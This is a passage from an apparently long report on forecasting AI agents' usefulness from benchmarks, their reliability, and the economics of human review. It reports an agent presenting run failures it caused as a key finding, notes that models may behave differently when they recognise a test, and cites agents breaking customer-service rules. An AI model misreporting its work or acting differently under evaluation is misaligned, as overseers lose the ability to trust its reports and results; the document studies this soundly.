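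Costa's last finding is that most of the evidence comes from one source. Of the 71 quantitative results in the collection, 52 came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. By a standard index of concentration, the collection is less diverse than if its results came equally from two sources. Costa chose systems partly for their usefulness in the planned analysis, so the exact share is weak evidence about AI evaluation as a whole, and Costa adds that the concentration is no criticism of METR. Still, the 52 results share any faults in METR's tasks, so their agreement doesn't count as 52 independent confirmations.

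### From a score to a job

The most direct way to see whether a high score carries over to a job is to have the model do the job. Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, tried this with tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch marks the output against a rubric of what it would expect from a human colleague. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to automate the task.

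In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision. They also warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier rubric items. For instance, models could propose promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

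When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the conclusions could easily have believed it. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a graph too crowded to make its point clear. Epoch's designer, given the same task, made a simple chart.

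The result was the same for newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others. None met the standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores on Epoch's own capability index. The test reflects the tastes of only one small organisation, which a new employee would also need time to learn. But Epoch has no obvious reason to make its index look like a bad guide to real work, and its standard is the one an employer would use.

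Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. This suggests that people may delegate work in jumps even if scores rise smoothly. When a model scores 65%, and probably even 90%, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. Once the output is good enough most of the time, the person may stop making the chart themselves.

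AI companies now also publish figures on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's research. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's models do worse on tasks that employees assign them than on METR's original suite. The agents still completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, as Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

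### Objections to the chart, and the replies

Many critics of the time-horizon chart start from this gap. Naam argues that automatically marked tests select for tidy problems, so the chart misleads people about real work. The ECI-based estimate for September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central figure for its own work and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply in-house 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 in a fairer comparison that uses the same models on both sides.

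Even the smaller ratios are very large, but several things could inflate them. The figure on the benchmark side comes from a conversion between two scales, not from a measurement by METR. Critics have told Naam that the ECI may be a poor basis for that conversion, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. They have also said that some tasks may be impossible. If one job in five were impossible as an employee assigned it, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would look far too short. The choice of success rate also matters a great deal, because an agent can have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and still finish nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks.

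A constant gap between tests and work would be easy to allow for in forecasts. If real-work horizons were always a thirtieth as long, they would follow the same curve about five doublings later, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's in-house horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Within METR's suite, however, Kwa and colleagues had found that success rose equally fast on messier and cleaner tasks. Four months of data from one company are not enough to settle whether the gap is growing, especially as employees may give agents harder work as their trust grows. Forecasts about real jobs depend on the answer, and more companies could help by publishing the same figures at regular intervals.

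Another objection, from Lewis, is that capability has no natural unit, so a straight line on the chart may reflect the choice of scale more than it reflects AI. Nguyen and Fithian accept part of this. A time horizon is a statistical estimate, whereas Moore's law and the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, to which people have compared the chart, track physical quantities. They still consider the link to human working time the chart's key idea, because it makes an otherwise meaningless score interpretable. In their analysis, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, although the relationship is flat between 2 and 30 minutes. They recommend publishing this relationship next to the time horizons, especially as test suites add longer tasks.

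The lack of a unit also matters less for practical questions than for claims about the speed of progress. Someone who wants to know when an agent will be able to do a particular eight-hour job needs only a measure that ranks models and jobs together correctly, and a date when a model will rank above that job.

For very long tasks, human time may stop measuring difficulty. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last. A month's work usually divides into parts, and a project of several years nearly always does. If large projects could always be divided into small enough parts, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some managing and others doing the parts. Horizons of 1,000 or 10,000 hours would then mean little. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people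 on a project benefit from a shared understanding that a list of tickets doesn't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need.

None of these replies addresses the possibility that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which would weaken the link between test results and real work no matter how realistic the tasks were.

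### Which tasks the forecasts fit

The forecasts work best for software and mathematics problems with a clear goal and a quick automatic check. On these problems, the exponential trend has held through several changes of method, and forecasts have mostly erred by underestimating progress. For extremely well-specified projects, even the measured horizon can be too low. Cotra judged in March that agents already had a horizon of over 100 hours on tasks such as the compiler, when METR's estimate for the best model was 12 hours.

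Success on these problems doesn't show that progress is accelerating elsewhere. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in three measures that focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test on which models cannot use external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that test and could have missed one.

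Success rates also vary within programming. Udinmwen reports OpenAI figures in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the systems that run a finished model. Both are technical jobs at the same company, but a single horizon for "software" would not predict either result. An employer would do better to estimate a success rate for each type of job and use the general trend only to judge how soon to test again.

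Forecasts are poor for work whose quality is a matter of judgment or takes months to become clear, such as choosing a research direction or designing a useful evaluation. Forecasters have no long series of results to extrapolate from, and experts are needed to produce each new result. Models may well be improving at such work, as the better marks for Opus 5.5 suggest, but Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish.

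## How reliable is a model that usually succeeds?

An agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its headline time horizon, and few managers would leave an employee with that record unsupervised. Anyone who wants to relax oversight needs to know how much shorter the tasks must be before the agent succeeds nearly every time, and whether the remaining failures follow a pattern that people can plan around.

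### From 50% to 99%

METR published two time horizons for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A pseudonymous forum user, tdko, quoted them at the time as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. A user who wants the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% has to choose tasks less than a fifth as long.

Both figures come from the same logistic curve, so together they determine its steepness, β, which is about 0.57. The curve then gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 99% horizon is about half a minute. The odds of success at that rate are 99 to 1, so the 50% horizon must be halved ln(99)/β times, or about 8.1 times, to reach it.

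| Success rate | Task length for GPT-5 | Halvings below the 50% horizon | Months until this horizon reaches 137 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 2.5 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 3.9 | 14 |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 5.2 | 19 |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 8.1 | 29 |

The last column uses the 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues and assumes that later models have equally steep curves. If so, an agent that succeeds at 137-minute tasks 99% of the time would arrive about 29 months after GPT-5, in early 2028.

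Only the first two rows are METR's own estimates. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of method and on any faulty tasks, because no agent can score 99% if one task in fifty is broken. METR expects the true 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are so alike.

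A newer pair of figures shows how fragile the extrapolation is. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. In a forum discussion, a METR researcher gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what they believed was the same model. Together, these figures imply a flatter curve, with a β of about 0.47, and a 99% horizon of 23 seconds. Taken literally, they mean that the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 99% horizon got shorter.

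This is probably noise. The two models' figures come from different versions of the test suite, and a few failures on easy tasks can flatten a curve, as happened with Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian report that curves with one steepness shared by all models predict unseen results better than curves with a separate steepness for each. Assuming a shared steepness means the 99% horizon always grows in proportion to the 50% horizon, but nobody has checked that assumption against enough very short tasks.

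*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and at an 80% success rate the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes. The post estimates 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than a minute for tasks picked at random.

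METR staff replied that their curve already reflects the spread in difficulty, because they fit it to all the tasks of each length. The post's author accepted that METR had not measured only typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He or she suspected that the post had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. That seems plausible, since many of the long tasks have only estimated times. Still, competent analysts have used much the same data to get 80% horizons ranging from a tenth of METR's figure to double it, and a 99% horizon would be even harder to agree on.

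### The same failures, or new ones each time

An agent with an average success rate of 50% might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half the tasks and never on the rest. GPT-5 falls between these two cases. It always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

Suppose that GPT-5 has an even chance on each task in the mixed third. Its average is then 50%, the same as that of an agent with an even chance on every task. But their results differ greatly if each agent tries every task five times:

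| | Succeeds all five times | Succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 3% of tasks | 97% of tasks |
| A third always, a third never, a third even | 34% of tasks | 66% of tasks |

Pass^k is the probability that a model succeeds in all k attempts at a task, and pass@k is the probability that it succeeds in at least one. Pass@k suits jobs in which a program can recognise a correct answer and discard the others, while pass^k suits jobs in which every attempt takes effect, such as answering customers.

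The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian looked at every set of repeated runs for all the AI systems in METR's data and found that 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures. If each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, about 60% would be.

Predictable failures are easier to guard against than random ones. A company that gives an agent the same kinds of jobs every week can test each kind several times, hand over the kinds the agent always gets right and keep the rest for its staff. Engineers can also look for the cause of a recurring failure. If an agent has an even chance of failing at any job, someone must check all of its work.

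Sorting jobs like this helps little with a job that comes up only once, and the company has to repeat the sorting when it changes the model, the tools or the instructions. Retrying doesn't help with tasks the agent never gets right. If the agent makes the same mistake each time, a reviewer could easily trust the wrong answer because the runs agree.

### Testing reliability directly

In a paper first circulated in February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability by repeating tests and introducing disturbances. A later version, for the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It also corrects a mistake that readers had spotted in the earlier calculation of consistency.

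Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the rest. A wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident, and nearly all the agents looked less predictable and less safe on the full set.

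Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words where the developer allowed it. They then calculated twelve scores, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

#### Consistency

The main consistency score uses the formula (2p − 1)² from the first section. An agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five and refuses it in the other two scores only 0.04 on that task. Other scores compare the actions the agent took, their order, and the time and money it spent.

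Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run. From run to run they chose similar kinds of action but in different orders, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Changing the order does no harm if the result is right, but it makes the work harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues think their test settings may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use, since developers often need some randomness to get the best accuracy.

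#### Robustness

To test robustness, the researchers compared each agent's accuracy under disturbed conditions with its normal accuracy. They gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed the format of data and the names of tool settings, and had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways.

Most agents still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording requests caused more trouble, and how much varied considerably between models, though the newest generally did somewhat better. An engineer might expect the opposite pattern. Sensitivity to wording matters because customers phrase the same request in different ways. The good results with failing tools and altered formats are less reassuring than they look, since the researchers tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

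#### Predictability

After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. The researchers then checked the ratings for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether the ratings match the success rate, so that work rated at 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether the agent gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure.

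Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

For oversight, discrimination is more useful than calibration. An agent that is right in 70% of its code reviews and reports 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a manager decide which reviews to check. If it reported higher confidence in its correct reviews, the manager could accept the high-confidence reviews and send the rest to a person, even if the percentages were wrong. Agents have made little progress in discrimination on open-ended tasks like GAIA's.

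#### Safety

The safety score covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the breach is. On τ-bench the rules concerned unauthorised changes, correct payments, identity checks and attempts to get round company policy. An AI model read the full record of each run and graded any violations as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

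Recent leading models broke the rules much less often, and each company's most capable model complied best. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Severe violations were rare.

The formula can still hide severe violations. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other dimensions would similarly obscure rare disasters. The grades also depend on the AI judge, which makes errors.

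#### Reliability against accuracy

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases it rose only slightly, although the models became substantially more accurate. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models from the three companies had similar scores, so switching supplier would not have improved reliability much.

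Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Models trained to reason at length were mostly more reliable than those without such training, but here too reliability improved less than accuracy.

Some of the small models' advantage may come from the formula, which gives a perfect score to a model that fails every time. When a model's success rate on a hard task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to zero, and it returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. A model can therefore look less reliable as it improves. If the formula were the whole explanation, consistency should be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. Across GAIA's three difficulty levels, the researchers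 mostly found a steady rise or fall instead, so the formula is probably not the only cause.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability and capability are the same only at the limit of perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They are answering the objection that reliability is just capability under another name, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. The formula shows how close to that limit an agent must be before its success rate guarantees high consistency. With an overall success rate of 50%, average consistency can be anything from 0 to 1. At 90% it must be at least 0.64, and at 99% at least 0.96.

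So the objection is fair for jobs an agent has almost mastered, where higher accuracy does bring consistency. It is weak for the harder jobs that people hand over as models improve. It also does not cover conditions outside the test, because an agent can score 99% on a benchmark and still fail when a customer rewords the request.

Another objection is that consistency is sometimes unwelcome. Someone who wants ideas for a product name doesn't want the same ten each time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and advise users to weight the dimensions of reliability to suit the job. The larger weakness is that they tested only two benchmarks, with a single scaffold for each, and a different scaffold could produce a different reliability profile.

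### Long chains of steps

Agents do long jobs as a series of steps, so small failure rates add up. If each step succeeds with probability p and any failure ruins the job, the chance of completing k steps is p^k. At 99% per step, an agent completes only 37% of 100-step jobs. At 99.9% per step it completes 90%, and to complete 99% it needs to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can repair its mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors leaves an uncorrected error on only one step in a thousand. It completes 90% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%. For long jobs, checking and repair can matter as much as avoiding errors.

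Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of a chain to METR's data. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is again the time a human needs for the task, and h is the 50% horizon, which now acts as a half-life. GPT-5's half-life is 137 minutes, so its chance of failure is about 0.5% for each minute the task would take a human. The formula doesn't include the agent's own working time. METR stresses that a time horizon is not how long an agent can work independently, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

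The model uses only one number per agent, and it fitted the original data reasonably well. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be 32% of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, that would be 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25 minutes.

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant rate by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool in studies of survival:

P(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ)

λ sets the overall failure rate, and κ sets how the rate changes as a task goes on. If κ is 1, the rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, failures become less likely the further the agent gets. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with recent leading models mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. For the people who attempted the same tasks it was about 0.37. More capable models had a lower λ, but their κ showed no clear trend.

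The results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. For a given 50% horizon, they do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than the horizon and worse on shorter ones. This weakens the case for letting agents work alone, because short tasks are the ones where they should be dependable.

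Hamilton inferred the falling rate by comparing tasks of different lengths, because METR's data show whether an agent succeeded on a task but not when it went wrong. Hamilton also points out that length and difficulty are closely tied in the data. The same pattern would appear if some tasks of every length were easy for each agent and others impossible, which is roughly what METR observed near GPT-5's horizon. A supervisor therefore can't assume that an agent an hour into a job has become less likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues cite an early counterexample, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which became erratic in long conversations until the company limited their length.

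The choice of curve makes a large difference at high success rates. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for another seven, with the logistic slightly favoured overall. The two nearly coincide in the middle of the range. At 99%, GPT-5's horizon would be two minutes with a constant failure rate, 30 seconds on the logistic curve, and about 14 seconds on a Weibull curve drawn through its two published horizons. Ord, using Hamilton's fits, puts the Weibull figure at a twentieth of the logistic one, which would be 1.5 seconds for GPT-5.

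Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain, which seems right. A company that needs 99% reliability can't use any of these curves to establish that an agent meets that standard, so it has to test the agent on the job itself.

### How many trials rule out a rare failure?

Testing for rare failures takes a lot of trials. Suppose an agent fails with probability q on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

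(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 such trials, the true failure rate could still be 1%. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in ten thousand takes 30,000. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

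METR's January suite has 228 tasks, so an agent that passed every one could still fail up to 1.3% of the time on new tasks of the same kind. The true limit is higher because the tasks belong to 79 families, and an agent tends to pass or fail tasks in the same family together. If each family counted as one independent trial, the limit would be nearly 4%. Repeating the tasks would add little information about new ones, since repeated runs mostly give the same result.

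Repeating the job is the right approach for a company that wants to know how reliably an agent does it, but this takes many more runs than evaluators usually make. The approximation is too rough for small n, but by the exact formula, an agent that succeeds six times out of six could still be failing at that job 39% of the time. When METR says an agent always succeeds on a task, the runs on that task alone leave this much uncertainty.

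Safety-critical industries set far stricter limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard whose top level requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, which would take 300,000 trials without such a failure to demonstrate. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No test programme could show that directly, and these industries don't rely on trials alone. Regulators require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, and engineers work through the ways each part of a system could fail.

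Time is also a constraint. METR says an evaluation of about 1,000 runs takes at least one to two weeks. At that pace, 30,000 runs would take more than six months. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 in less than half that time, so the developer might well have replaced the model before the test ended.

The 3/n limit also holds only if the agent's real work resembles the trials. An airline's agent might always mishandle bookings for unaccompanied children, which make up one booking in a thousand. A set of 300 randomly chosen trials would have a 74% chance of including no such booking, in which case the airline would correctly conclude that the failure rate was below 1%. If the airline then advertised a service for children travelling alone and their share of bookings rose to 5%, the same agent would fail on at least 5% of bookings.

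Records from actual use avoid some of these problems, because a busy company can collect thousands of runs a day from the work it cares about. But a run counts as a success only if a person or a reliable check has confirmed that nothing went wrong, so the company has to review a great many runs before it can show that its agent needs less review.

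## Does a lower failure rate make human review less worthwhile?

If a company has checked enough of its agent's work to know how often the agent makes a harmful mistake, it can limit human review to cases where the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. This is the strongest argument for reviewing less as agents improve, because it holds even if reviewers are competent and mistakes are expensive.

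### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an action contains a harmful error, s the catch rate (the share of those errors that a reviewer stops), H the harm from an error that nobody stops, and c the cost of one review. Reviewing the action is worthwhile when

p × s × H > c

Suppose an error does $10,000 of harm, reviewers stop half of all errors, and a review costs $5, or six minutes of work at $50 an hour.

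| Chance of a harmful error | Expected saving per review | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 | $45 |
| 0.1% | $5 | $0 |
| 0.01% | $0.50 | −$4.50 |

Review breaks even at an error rate of c/(sH), which is 0.1% here. Below that rate, the company would do better to spend the money on something else.

Manufacturers have long reasoned this way. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from W. Edwards Deming, an expert on industrial quality. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a later repair, and otherwise inspect none. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each chip, and repairing a set with a faulty chip cost $30, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of chips were faulty. Only 0.015% were, and testing wasted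 $17.76 for every 60 chips. But in a department store where a check cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, checking everything saved money even at one mistake per thousand transactions.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which strengthens the case for stopping review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a version of the rule in which a reviewed item still has some chance r of being wrong. Review is then worthwhile only if p is greater than r + c/H. If r is as large as p, review is pointless even if c is zero. For example, a reviewer who catches half the errors but spoils one correct output in a thousand does more harm than good once the agent's error rate falls below 0.2%.

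A company can also apply the rule to each action separately, using the agent's confidence ratings. The amount of review needed then depends on more than the average error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system's confidence ratings were better at predicting its mistakes.

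### A lower rate on many more actions

People give more work to an agent that makes fewer mistakes. If a company's agent goes from 1,000 actions a year to 100,000 while its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, its expected errors rise from 10 a year to 100. At $10,000 of harm per error, the expected annual harm before any review rises from $100,000 to $1 million.

Something similar may have happened across the industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Over those two years, incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, while total incidents roughly quadrupled. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

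Higher volume doesn't change the rule for a single action. At an error rate of 0.1%, reviewing all 100,000 actions would take 10,000 hours and cost $500,000, the same amount it would save. But higher volume does make a one-time improvement more valuable. A $200,000 project that halves the error rate would save $50,000 a year at the old scale and $500,000 at the new one. Growth is therefore a better reason to have developers study the errors and fix the system than to add approvals.

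The rule also treats actions as independent, although an agent may build on its own earlier mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (*Data Governance*, 2026) models this with the formula

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

T is the average cost per action, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β is how strongly unreviewed errors spread. The model assumes that reviewers catch every error. If β is zero, T is lowest when either all actions or none are reviewed, as in Deming's rule. If errors spread, T can be lowest when only some actions are reviewed. In the worked examples, when the expected harm is about a third of the review cost, about a fifth of the agent's actions should be reviewed. When the harm rises to 80% of the review cost, the share reviewed should rise to 92%. Deming's rule would recommend no review in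 either case.

### Rare, very large losses

The $10,000 in the example is an average, which a rare disaster can dominate. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion-dollar loss adds $1,000 of expected harm to every action, compared with $10 from ordinary errors at a rate of 0.1%. The company would probably not see the danger in its records, since 100,000 actions have a 90% chance of passing without such a loss. By the 3/n rule, the company would need three million actions without a disaster to rule out a risk this large.

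The company may not have to review every action to prevent the disaster. If only one action in 1,000 could cause it, perhaps because that action changes a payment system, each of those actions carries $1 million of expected harm. Reviewing those 100 actions would cost $500. Even when the agent is nearly always right, then, there is good reason to choose which actions to review by the damage they could do. This approach works only if the company can identify the dangerous actions in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that nobody can list every possible sequence of actions and failures for agents built to be flexible.

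Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing even as incidents become rarer relative to use. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. More recently, Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in its AI search summaries. A sum claimed in a lawsuit is not yet a loss, and Rosanes notes that the company behind the Trout report sells insurance for AI agents. Still, one would expect larger losses as people give agents more consequential work.

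A company may also ignore losses that fall on others. If it has only $50 million to lose, its own expected loss from the billion-dollar disaster is $50 per action, and other people bear the remaining $950. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that skipping checks can therefore be rational for each firm while risk builds up for everyone. They expect the temptation to skip checks to grow because automation gets cheaper much faster than human checking does.

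*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model in which owners don't always buy too little verification. But when all firms are exposed to a common risk, society gains if each moves a little of its spending from AI capacity to verification.

### Mistakes that many copies share

At an error rate of 0.1%, the company should expect about 100 errors in 100,000 actions. If the errors are independent, the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130, and the company can budget for about $1 million of harm. Suppose instead that all the risk comes from a single fault in the model, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing and would make every action fail. The expected loss is still $1 million, but the company will almost certainly lose nothing, and if the fault does appear it will lose $1 billion.

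Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express the problem as a formula. When N agents act together, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's error and ρ is the average correlation between agents. Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second, so the second term is the minimum variance. When Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, this minimum was about half the variance of a single model. The correlation was higher between more capable models.

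When agents in the simulated markets had good information, their shared behaviour did no harm, and adding more AI traders brought prices closer to the true value. But when every agent received the same misleading commentary, pricing errors in markets with a full share of AI traders were five to seven times the baseline.

Buying models from different suppliers may offer less protection than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across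 568 questions, though some answers may have leaked into the training data.

These results come from tests and simulations, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence for such failures in deployed systems as limited. Insurers are still worried because, according to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims.

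### Review as a source of evidence

When many actions share a fault, a reviewer who catches one error can stop the rest. Suppose the company reviews one action in every 1,000, for a total of 100 reviews costing $500. If the fault appears, a reviewer who catches half of all errors will find it on the second review, on average. By then about 2,000 actions have gone wrong, doing $20 million of harm instead of $1 billion. Since the fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, the expected saving is $980,000. Under the simple rule, the same reviews would be worth $500.

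This calculation assumes that the company can stop the agent immediately and that the reviewer can recognise the fault. A reviewer who doesn't know what to look for could miss it every time.

The company can also use sampling to check whether p is still low. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen actions costs $5,000. If the true error rate is 0.1%, a reviewer who catches half the errors has only about a 1% chance of finding three or more. If the rate has climbed back to 1%, the chance is 88%, so finding three errors would be a sensible trigger for bringing back routine review. If the audit finds no errors, the reviewer may still have missed some. For a reviewer who catches half the errors, the upper limit on the error rate from the 3/n rule doubles to 6/n.

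Deming's rule has the same safeguard. According to SPC for Excel, "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know the supplier's process is stable. An agent's process can change whenever its developer updates the model or users give it a new kind of work.

The television maker also tested every finished set, so it would find a faulty chip even if nobody had inspected the chip on arrival. Many users of agents have no such later test, and a bad clause that an agent puts in a contract may go unnoticed for years. If these users stop reviewing, they also lose their main way of learning the error rate, so they need sampled audits long after routine review has ended.

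### Reading mammograms with fewer radiologists

In breast cancer screening, evidence has already led to less human review. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader.

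The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and they found more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rates, and Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
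| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the main evidence of what screening missed. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI support if it raised the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its standard, but it didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts (82 against 93), but chance could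 easily explain that difference. The improvement in sensitivity is better supported.

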